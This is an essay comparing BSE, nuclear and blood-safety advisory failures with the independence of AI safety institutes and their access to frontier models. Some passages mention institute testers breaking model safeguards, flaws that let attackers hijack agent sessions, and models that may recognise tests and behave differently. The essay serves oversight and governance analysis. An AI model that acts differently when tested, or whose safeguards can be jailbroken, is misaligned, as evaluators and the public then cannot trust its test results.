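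In 2010 a new government moved nutrition policy in England and some food labelling from the Food Standards Agency back to ministries. Three years later, inspectors found horsemeat in products sold as beef. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, reported that the division of duties had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. Separation creates a continuing risk that neither body may deal with a danger because each thinks the other is handling it.

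Advice on BSE also started to improve before the split. In December 1997 the government had to decide whether to ban the sale of beef on the bone. SEAC set out what might happen under each option and left the choice to ministers, which van Zwanenberg and Millstone praise as a break with earlier practice. MAFF still had both of its roles, but the March 1996 announcement had discredited the old approach and a new government had come in. Some of the improvement credited to the FSA may therefore be due to the scandal.

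#### Japan's nuclear regulator

Until 2012 Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and this affected what the public heard. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the power company Chubu Electric disclosed that in 2007 the agency had asked it to arrange friendly questions at a public meeting about one of its plants. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the regulators and the owner of the Fukushima plant had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power to the plant. The commission called the disaster man-made and said the industry had captured its regulators.

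Japan had a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the industry ministry and was supposed to check the first one's work. In the early 1990s it examined whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It asked the power companies to explain in writing why this was unnecessary, then left its guidelines unchanged. Being outside the ministry evidently did little good while the commission still relied on the companies for its arguments.

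The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both bodies in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and can remove them only on grounds set out in law. The law also restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2016 that the authority had shown independence and openness, but needed better inspections and more skilled staff. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. This was its first such refusal, and the old agency seems unlikely to have made the same decision.

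The authority still faced pressure to go along with the government's energy policy. In 2022 its officials met privately with the industry ministry about letting reactors run for more than 60 years. The authority approved the new rules in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenting commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, explained his objections in public, whereas under the old system outsiders might never have learned that anyone disagreed.

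The Japanese record is the most encouraging of these cases, but nobody can say how much the change of ministry contributed. Japan moved the regulator after a disaster that had frightened the whole country, and at the same time it rewrote the safety standards, gave the commissioners legal protection and limited the movement of staff.

#### Reassurance from a health department

The Infected Blood Inquiry, which reported in May 2024, shows what can happen when a department responsible for health reassures the public. In the 1970s and 1980s, the National Health Service (NHS) infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis through blood and blood products, about 3,000 of whom have died. In May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who ran the national centre for monitoring infectious disease, urged the health department to withdraw American blood products because of the risk of AIDS. The department thought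 this premature, and ministers kept saying there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products transmitted the disease.

The inquiry accepted that it was literally true to say transmission was unproven, but found the wording misleading because officials already thought transmission was likely. The wording gave patients no indication of how much evidence there was. Describing the BSE risk as "remote" had the same weakness.

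This case is weaker evidence against separation than it first appears, because the health department had interests of its own even though no agriculture ministry was involved. It ran the service treating these patients, and withdrawing the products would have left many people with haemophilia short of treatment. It was also the sponsor department for the drug industry, a role that a House of Commons committee criticised in 2005 and recommended giving to the trade ministry. The inquiry's chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, thought that the later concealment served "to save face and to save expense", and any department that has made a mistake can have those motives. An adviser therefore needs distance from whoever would have to admit a mistake or pay for it, which may be the government itself.

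### Who controls the AI bodies

Andy Burnham, who had just become Prime Minister, broke up DSIT in July 2026. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists AISI among the responsibilities that moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the rest of the government. AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT in late November.

DSIT sponsored its industry much as MAFF had. It promoted AI investment, and in February 2025 it announced the institute's new name together with a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed the same year. The OpenAI agreement covered both possible investment in British data centres and the sharing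 of technical information with AISI, which tested the company's models. AISI also has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind, according to its website. None of this shows that AISI softened a finding, but an official who wanted the investment would have had a reason to hope that it would.

The July changes did less to separate these interests than they might seem to. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes them as scattering technology policy across government, and several of DSIT's duties did go elsewhere, but AISI, AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI all moved to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce, in an office that serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, is to pursue the opportunities AI offers for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

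The Cabinet Office therefore has a different conflict of interest from MAFF's. It promotes the industry less than DSIT did, but it wants hundreds of thousands of civil servants to use the industry's products. If AISI found that a model already used in several ministries had unreliable safeguards, publishing that finding would embarrass AISI's own parent department. This puts the Cabinet Office closer to the health department's position over blood products than to MAFF's over beef.

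Some people have also worked on both safety and growth. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones across the UK", areas the government has set aside for data centres. She is now AISI's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser.

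This closeness has the benefits that Franklin's argument would predict. A warning from someone who already advises the Prime Minister is unlikely to take 17 months to reach him. AISI's directors can also write to him themselves, as they did on 29 November 2026. His office published their letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the next day. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also note that it depends on the companies' goodwill, a dependence that a change of ministry would not remove.

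CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the US Department of Commerce, a department whose main purpose is to help American business. When Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the centre in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and told it to help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI's own remit therefore includes part of the job of promoting the industry, whereas MAFF's vets had to work beside colleagues who promoted farming.

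In an early report, published in September 2025, CAISI said that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American ones and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well be right, and CAISI described its tests in some detail. But they suited a department that promotes American companies, so an equally blunt report on an American model would be a better test of the centre's independence.

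The EU AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, which also funds and promotes European technology. When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it made one unit responsible for AI safety, another for enforcing the rules, and others for supporting innovation and AI research. The Commission had taken food safety away from its farming and industry departments after BSE, but it put AI safety and AI promotion under one director. Defenders of this arrangement could reply that both jobs need the same scarce experts, and that the Office, unlike AISI or CAISI, can help enforce a law backed by fines.

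The table compares the three AI bodies with the two regulators that governments separated from a sponsor ministry.

| Body | Parent | Parent's interest in the industry | Who appoints and can remove its leaders | Who sets its budget and remit | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cabinet Office; DSIT until July 2026 | AI strategy and wider use of AI in government | Ministers and senior civil servants | The government | No statute of its own |
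| CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Growth of American business | Department of Commerce | The department sets the remit; Congress funds NIST | Set up by the department, not by Congress |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital department | Investment in European technology | The Commission | The Commission, within the EU budget | A Commission decision; the AI Act gives it tasks |
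| Food Standards Agency | None; answers to Parliament through health ministers | None directly | Health ministers, who can remove the chair only on set grounds | Parliament | Food Standards Act 1999 |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority | Attached to Japan's environment ministry | No duty to promote nuclear power | The prime minister with parliament's consent; removal only on set grounds | Parliament | Its own founding Act |

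No law protects the head of any of the AI bodies from dismissal over an unwelcome finding. The EU AI Office comes closest to the older regulators because the AI Act gives it tasks that the Commission cannot cancel on its own, but its director is an ordinary Commission official.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that planned legislation would make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Two years later the institute still had no legal powers over companies, and a new prime minister had been able to move it to a new parent department in his first week. An Act might not have stopped that move. But if it had set out the institute's duties and its right to publish, as the Food Standards Act did for the FSA, ministers would have needed Parliament's approval to remove them.

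## Setting the question and choosing the experts

Moving advisers out of a sponsor department does little good if officials then ask them the wrong question or pick the wrong people to answer it. A MAFF official told the BSE Inquiry that the ministry needed outside bodies to make its public statements credible, and so depended on their findings. In testimony quoted by van Zwanenberg and Millstone, he said that "the key to it is setting up the Committee, who is on it", and what it investigates.

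### Four eminent scientists and a very broad question

Ministers asked the Southwood Working Party to advise on the implications of BSE "and matters relevant thereto", according to a parliamentary answer from July 1988 (Hansard, *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy*). Southwood's three colleagues were the virologist Anthony Epstein, the neurologist Sir John Walton, and William Martin, a former director of an animal disease institute in Edinburgh. All four were eminent, but none specialised in the family of diseases that includes BSE. MAFF and the Department of Health jointly provided the secretariat.

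This broad remit let the members raise whatever they liked, and on their first day they used that freedom to demand the destruction of sick cattle. But it also meant that nobody had asked them anything specific. If ministers had asked which tissues of an infected but healthy-looking cow might be dangerous to eat, and how sure the scientists were, the group would have had to answer or admit that it could not. Because the question was only about "implications", the group could leave out the possible danger from these tissues and still appear to have done its job.

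Critics thought the government had chosen the Southwood group's members for their views. When the link to human disease became public in March 1996, Richard Lacey said that ministers picked people "whose views are concordant with their policy". Southwood answered, in The Independent's *How ministers had to eat their words*, that he hoped the government had picked people it thought were expert but "who would actually give it practical advice". This is a weak rebuttal, because someone has to decide what counts as practical. In 2001, The Independent's *Whitehall 'failed to learn from BSE crisis'* reported the view of Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, who had sat on the BSE Inquiry, that the government's unclear way of choosing experts on foot-and-mouth disease was reminiscent of the Southwood group.

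The group showed some independence, though. Southwood testified that before it started work, Sir Derek Andrews, MAFF's most senior civil servant, told him he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reported that Andrews disputed this and said there was no record of any such remark. Whoever was right, the group's first recommendation included compensation for farmers, which was bound to cost money.

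The committee's lack of specialists probably did more harm than any bias in its selection. John Wilesmith, MAFF's own epidemiologist, wrote the report's chapter on how the disease was spreading, and the members did not review it. The report predicted that at most 20,000 cattle would catch BSE, but more than 180,000 did. Specialists might have made the same mistake, since the forecast assumed that the feed ban would work. But a committee that hasn't checked its main evidence cannot tell readers how far to trust it, and this evidence came from the ministry the committee was supposed to advise independently.

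### The ban that seemed impossible

Cattle carry BSE for years before they look ill. Removing sick animals from the food supply therefore left many infected ones in it, and nobody had a test to detect them. The obvious precaution was to stop people eating the brains of any cattle, including those that looked healthy. The Southwood group suggested that makers of baby food should avoid some offal, but it did not recommend a legal ban on using it in food for everyone else.

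Southwood explained why in a 1996 New Scientist interview that van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote. "We felt it was a no-goer," he said, adding that MAFF already thought the group's proposals "pretty revolutionary". So the members left out a precaution at least partly because they expected ministers to reject it.

Readers of the report in 1989 could not have known that. They saw a scientific committee recommend some measures and not others, and would naturally have assumed that the scientists thought the others unnecessary. Suppose that a reader begins by thinking it equally likely that the committee believes a ban is justified or that it does not. If committees always recommend the bans they believe in, silence settles the matter. But if they hold back four out of five of those bans as politically hopeless, the chance that a silent committee privately favours one is

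(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44.

A reader who took the silence as a scientific conclusion would be wrong almost half the time. Ministers could misread it the same way, either in good faith or because it was convenient.

The guess about ministers was also bad. MAFF banned the offal nine months after the group reported. John MacGregor, the agriculture minister who had earlier refused to pay for the slaughter of sick cattle, later said that he had overruled his scientific advisers to impose the ban. Farmers Weekly's *Minister over-rode officials to ban offal* (1998) reports his evidence that he was worried about cattle incubating the disease. MacGregor had good reason to stress his own caution, and pressure from food companies had helped bring about the ban. Still, the ban was clearly possible. Stephen Dealler estimated that between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 people ate about 30,000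 infected cattle that were at least halfway to showing symptoms. An earlier ban would have kept the most dangerous parts of some of those animals out of food.

Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2001), in *The politics of expert advice*, argue that the Southwood group gave "spurious scientific legitimation" to decisions that other departments, the meat industry or the public might not otherwise have accepted. They say this was partly deliberate and partly inadvertent. In the offal episode it looks inadvertent, if Southwood's account is right.

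### The inquiry's rules for committees

The BSE Inquiry found that by the 1990s departments treated expert advice as if it determined policy. The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* summed up the finding by saying that MAFF and the Department of Health had "virtually delegated policy-making to SEAC". Officials asked the committee what they should do, its members considered what was practicable as well as what was dangerous, and the departments adopted the answer. Ministers could then say, as they did in March 1996, that scientists had guided them throughout, but nobody accountable to voters had openly weighed the danger against the cost. Officials who defer to a committee also have little reason to check its assumptions, and they did not check SEAC's mistaken assumption about how slaughterhouses dealt with spinal cord.

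The BSE inquiry recommended that a department define its questions as precisely as it can before it chooses committee members, because the questions determine what expertise it needs. It also said that members should declare their interests and that a lay member can be valuable. When a policy decision is at stake, the committee should normally set out the options and their likely consequences instead of making a single recommendation. The department should keep enough experts of its own to understand the advice and judge whether the reasoning is sound.

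The rule about options applies most directly to the "no-goer". A list of options would have had to include a ban on all cattle brains, which MacGregor could then have rejected himself. The rule about in-house experts would have helped less in 1989, because a review of Wilesmith's chapter might have gone to his own colleagues at MAFF. An in-house check is much more useful when a second department can also carry it out.

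The government issued its first *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees* (Office of Science and Technology, 2001) the year after the inquiry reported, and revised it in 2007 and 2011. Research Professional News' *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees* (2011) traces the consultation behind the 2011 revision to the sacking of David Nutt, the head of the government's drugs advisory council.

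Several of the inquiry's rules survive in the current version, the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021). A committee should be clear about its role before it starts work. Members' declarations of interest go on a public web page, and members should withdraw from discussions in which they have a conflict. The chair must make sure the committee considers "unorthodox and contrary scientific views", which in 1990 would have included Lacey's. Scientists from government laboratories may give evidence but would not normally be members or take part in decisions. This last rule would have kept Wilesmith from joining the Southwood group, which he never did, but it might not have stopped him from drafting a chapter.

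The code is guidance, and a committee that cannot follow part of it only has to record why. It is also written for committees that advise departments, whereas AISI's staff work inside a department.

### Who sits on the AI panels

The three main international panels on AI differ most in how they treat people who work for AI companies.

| | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
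|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair leads the writers; governments and international bodies nominate a separate advisory panel | The European Commission, up to 60 members | The General Assembly, from names the Secretary-General recommends |
| Role of company staff | Companies comment on drafts | Members must be independent of AI providers | No ban on company employees |
| Interests | Contributors' affiliations appear in the report | Members' declarations are public | Members must disclose conflicts |
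| Policy recommendations | None | Advises on enforcing the AI Act | Findings must not prescribe policy |

All three have a more precise remit than the Southwood group, but it also excludes some topics. The UN panel may consider only non-military uses of AI, so its assessments will not mention doubts about autonomous weapons. A careless reader could mistake that omission for reassurance, much as readers of the Southwood report could about offal. A sentence in each assessment stating what the panel was not allowed to examine would largely prevent this.

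The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. This should make another "no-goer" less likely, because writers who recommend nothing have less reason to guess what ministers will accept. But the BSE Inquiry wanted committees to set out the policy options, as SEAC did over beef on the bone. A report that covers only the evidence leaves that work to officials, and many governments have no equivalent of AISI to do it for them.

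Governments could still influence the report through the advisory panel they nominate, which comments on drafts, although the writers have the final say over the text. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the January 2025 edition. Their staff could correct technical errors that few outsiders would notice, but they could also press for softer wording about their own products. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies would let readers distinguish corrections from pressure, which a list of reviewers does not.

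### Ian Hogarth's investments

The British government faced the problem of industry ties as soon as it had to choose a leader for its AI taskforce. In June 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who owned shares in several AI companies. Two months earlier he had written in the Financial Times that governments should slow the race towards "God-like AI", so his investments had evidently not made him complacent about the risks.

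*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes what he agreed with the department's most senior civil servant. Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department did not consider it within scope.

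He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 then and £300,000 at the sale, he would have received £100,000. Selling private shares can take months, and without this rule he could have profited in the meantime from anything his own organisation did to raise a company's value.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. The agreement made an exception for interests he held only as a minority, passive investor in a pooled fund.

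These are serious restrictions, and the price rule is stricter than a promise to sell. Their effect still depends heavily on what counts as "within scope". The register does not name the other companies in which Hogarth had interests that the department judged irrelevant, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. The civil servant who made it also ran the department that was promoting AI investment. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models might benefit considerably from a reassuring AISI report without being a company that AISI tests.

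The EU panel's rules would have barred Hogarth from serving while he owned shares in Anthropic, and his position at Plural might have ruled him out even after he sold them. Britain would then have lost a chair who knew the industry and was worried about it.

### Independence and expertise

People who oppose strictly excluding experts with industry ties point out that the companies building frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them. The Southwood group lends this view some support. Critics have not focused on its members' ties to the beef trade, but the members' lack of specialist knowledge left them dependent on MAFF. Still, the BSE case does not show that independence and expertise were incompatible, because some specialists in diseases like BSE worked in publicly funded laboratories. The choice between independence and expertise is harder for AI.

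Research on drug regulation suggests that the kind of tie an expert has to industry matters. In a 2014 study, the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties. Those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. By that logic, an AI expert who has worked with several developers may be a fairer judge of one company's model than someone who has worked only with that company. This reasoning does not apply to questions on which all the companies share an interest, such as whether anyone knows enough about their safeguards to rely on them.

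A panel can also use people's knowledge without giving them a vote. The British code allows industry experts to contribute to a committee's work, and the EU has a separate advisory forum that includes companies. This works well for questions of fact but less well when the panel doesn't know what to ask, so a panel probably needs some members who have recently worked on frontier models, even if they have since left the industry and sold their shares. Filling the remaining seats with academics would not guarantee independence, since companies can also have influence through universities.

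One adviser's industry work helped to protect the public from BSE. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that he told officials in confidence that, as a private consultant to the pet food industry, he had recommended keeping cattle offal out of pet food. The government banned the offal from human food only after learning this. If he had declared the work publicly, someone might have asked sooner why people were still eating the offal.

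## Getting the information that companies hold

The consultant to the pet food industry knew something the government's experts did not, and officials learned it only because he chose to tell them. Other facts about BSE took years to reach the advisers who needed them, and in the meantime honest people gave wrong advice. In some cases the meat trade had the missing fact, and in others MAFF had it or could have found it out but did not try.

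### The secrecy of 1987

MAFF depended on private vets to find new cases of BSE. A vet who saw an unusual illness could send samples to one of the ministry's regional centres, which passed the strangest ones on to the Central Veterinary Laboratory. But in the first half of 1987 hardly any vets knew there was a new disease to look for. A vet who saw a staggering cow would probably have suspected something familiar, such as a lack of magnesium, and would have had no reason to send off its brain.

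The laboratory's pathologists knew about the disease, but their managers restricted discussion of it, partly because they feared a political reaction and damage to exports. The managers were also unsure what the pathologists had found, which was a better reason for caution. That uncertainty could justify delaying a public announcement, but hardly withholding the information from the ministry's own vets, since finding more cases was the quickest way to resolve it. The first scientific description appeared in the Veterinary Record at the end of October 1987, about a year after the pathologists had recognised the disease.

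The BSE Inquiry concluded that the restriction had slowed the collection of data on the spread of BSE and should not have happened. Nobody can say exactly how much harm the delay did. MAFF banned the suspect feed in June 1988. If earlier reports from vets had brought the ban forward by even two or three months, fewer cattle would have eaten infected meal while the disease was spreading fast.

MAFF continued to withhold data after the disease was public. Between 1989 and 1991 the epidemiologist Roy Anderson repeatedly asked for its main BSE database so that he could study the epidemic independently, and the ministry refused. When he got the data several years later, he found that poor enforcement of the feed rules had had a serious effect. According to The Independent, he told the inquiry that he could have pressed for action much sooner if he had received the data when he first asked. Anderson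 had a grievance, and ministers might have ignored him anyway. But in 1990 MAFF's advisers could have used an estimate like the one his group published in Nature in 1996, that more than 700,000 infected cattle had entered the human food supply, most of them long before they would have shown symptoms.

### Where the rest of the cow went

To work out how people might be exposed to BSE, advisers needed to know which cattle tissues went into which products. Butchers take only part of a cow. Gelatine makers use the bones and hides, renderers take the fat and waste, and in the 1980s some makers of medicines and cosmetics used glands, serum and other tissues.

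Each trade held only part of the information. Government was similarly divided, with MAFF responsible for food, the Department of Health for medicines and the Department of Trade and Industry for cosmetics. Nobody had the job of questioning every trade and putting the answers together, so the information could remain incomplete even if companies hid nothing. Officials therefore tended to deal with each product when somebody happened to raise it.

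When the Food Standards Agency opened in 2000, SEAC still did not know how food companies had used mechanically recovered beef (a cheap paste made from scraps left on the bone) between 1980 and 1995. The agency investigated at SEAC's request. Just Food reported the agency's estimate of around 5,000 tonnes a year and noted that an exact figure was hard to establish. By then the information was mainly useful for forecasting how many people would fall ill. If officials had had it in 1989, they could have seen which products to deal with first.

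### Spinal cord in cheap meat

Processors made mechanically recovered meat by pressing stripped bones at high pressure to remove the remaining meat. The paste went into products such as cheap burgers and sausages. The bones often included the backbone, and the spinal cord that runs through it is one of the most infectious tissues in a cow with advanced BSE.

The offal ban of November 1989 required slaughterhouses to remove the spinal cord. In 1990 SEAC advised that processors could still be allowed to use backbones, because it assumed that slaughterhouses were removing all of the cord. SEAC did not change this advice until late 1995.

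People who worked in slaughterhouses knew that the rules on removing spinal cord were not working. They sawed each carcass in half lengthwise, and if the saw strayed from the centre, some cord could stay in its bony channel, where it was awkward to remove. Local councils employed the meat inspectors, and their standards varied. Slaughterhouse owners had no reason to volunteer that they were breaking the rules. MAFF officials believed that the rules were working and told SEAC so, and SEAC's members were in no position to check.

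A national Meat Hygiene Service took over inspection from the councils in April 1995. Later that year, government vets making unannounced visits found pieces of spinal cord in carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat. SEAC changed its advice once it learned of this, and in December ministers banned making mechanically recovered meat from cattle backbones.

A few lapses were enough to undermine the advice, because processors mixed bones from many animals. Suppose that workers left some cord in one carcass in 100, and that a processor pressed 200 backbones in a batch. The chance that the batch contained no cord at all would be

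0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13, or 13 per cent.

Most of those cattle would have been healthy, so most of the cord would have been harmless. But a committee that believed every backbone was clean would have put the chance at 100 per cent. Food companies used 5,000 tonnes of the paste a year, or about 25,000 tonnes while SEAC's advice stood. Nobody knows how much of it was infected, though researchers regard it as one of the likelier ways people caught BSE.

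The government already had the legal power to inspect slaughterhouses in 1990, so it could have sent vets unannounced to check for spinal cord five years earlier than it did. A lack of power therefore does not explain the mistake. SEAC needed somebody to test its assumption.

### What the AI institutes get to see

AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assessed its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. Anthropic could use the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, but the institutes did not publish their results until four weeks later.

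How much access testers get matters as much as when they get it. If a tester can only send a model questions and it refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Developers can resolve this by supplying a version without the safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had given the institutes such versions, along with unpublished details of how their safeguards worked. OpenAI also reported that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

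AISI has had similar success in breaking safeguards. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, its testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. SEAC lacked this kind of direct observation, which is closer to an unannounced visit to a slaughterhouse than to a ministry's assurance about one.

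But AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train the leading models. A high test score could mean that a model is very capable or that its developer trained it on similar questions, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. Training records could also help researchers study whether models recognise tests and behave differently as a result, which The Star lists among AISI's research subjects.

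Testers also have to assume that the model and safeguards they examined are the ones the public will use. A developer might have good reasons to change a filter the week after the test, and the published result would then describe a product that no longer exists. Like SEAC's belief about spinal cord, this assumption is plausible and usually harmless, but somebody needs to check it. An institute could check by repeating a sample of its tests on the public version without warning the company.

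It is harder to know what American developers may keep from CAISI. The Commerce Department announced the 2024 agreements without publishing their text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. Without these documents, readers cannot tell whether CAISI found no problem in some area because the developer had not let it look there.

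### The dispute of September 2026

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. By September, AISI's early access was in doubt.

Anthropic did not give AISI its next version, Mythos 5.1, and said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" for the time being. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

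The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official told Bloomberg that Politico's report was accurate (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

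That reason deserves some weight. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and the request was only for a delay. But a delay can make a test much less useful. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can examine the public version as any customer could, but it can no longer influence the decision to release it.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico but appeared to have complied with the White House's request to withhold models from British testers. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither company immediately answered Reuters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that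 the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) explained that American developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted.

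The pressure came from a government that said it was protecting its own security, so this was not regulatory capture. Similarly, in the BSE case, MAFF rather than the beef trade refused Anderson the database. In both cases an official body controlled information that an independent adviser wanted.

Washington's influence over access also extended beyond this dispute. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had described the administration dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that needs the White House's approval to reach its customers has a strong reason to cooperate with American testers. CAISI's access may therefore be more secure than AISI's, even though both rely on voluntary agreements.

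Another recent change has brought the American centre closer to the White House. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre may get hold of a model easily but have more trouble publishing a finding that the White House dislikes.

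### What the law can demand

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can use the AI Act to demand documents from a developer, including a description of how it trained its model. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can test the model, with independent experts if it chooses. It can demand access to the source code as well as the finished product for those tests. A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine.

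The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. They also have gaps. The Act does not oblige developers to let the Office test every model before release. Many developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to sending the Office a report on a high-risk model's dangers and safeguards by the time they put it on the European market, but they write that report themselves. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1, may owe the Office very little information about it.

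California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on what companies write. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders might otherwise not hear about. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

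The law gives California no right to test a model. It lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Explained redactions are more useful than silence because readers can see that something is missing. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

If California's rules had applied to slaughterhouses in 1990, each owner would have had to publish a plan for removing spinal cord and report serious failures. Honest owners would have reported the failures they knew about. But an owner who sincerely believed his workers removed all the cord would have had nothing to report, and SEAC's mistake might well have gone uncorrected.

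### The cost of an unwelcome finding

A body that depends on goodwill has something to lose each time it publishes bad news about a company. Suppose that an institute expects to test 20 more models from one developer, and that it sees a 10 per cent chance that a blunt report will end the relationship. Publishing the report then costs it, on average,

0.1 × 20 = 2 future tests.

If the institute's staff think the blunt wording is worth less to the public than two tests, they will soften it. They could do so without caring about the company's profits, because they may sincerely believe that more testing makes people safer. The incentive to soften the wording grows as the relationship improves, because the institute has more future tests to lose. An institute that expected to test only one more model would risk just a tenth of a test.

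Companies find it easier to accept bad news about a flaw they can fix. Once the developer repairs a flaw that testers found, the published story is that the process worked, and the developer has a better product. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The developer gets no such benefit from a sentence such as "the company would not tell us how it trained this model, so we cannot say how reliable our results are", so an institute that wants to keep its access has more reason to leave it out.

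Companies also risk their reputations if they cut off an institute. Journalists noticed within weeks that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, and a developer that withdrew access straight after a critical report would be suspected of hiding something. The real chance of losing access may be far below 10 per cent, but officials act on the risk they perceive, and the September dispute probably made losing access easier to imagine.

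There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has changed a finding to protect its access. AISI has said that it found major gaps in every leading model, which a timid institute would be unlikely to say, and de Zoete did not conceal the loss of Mythos 5.1. However, two of AISI's practices would make it hard to detect whether it had softened a finding. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Its first published test results, in May 2024, also identified the five models only by colours, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards had failed, though later reports have named models. Both practices have innocent explanations, including the danger of publishing instructions for an attack.

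The best evidence that dependence can distort an inspector's findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

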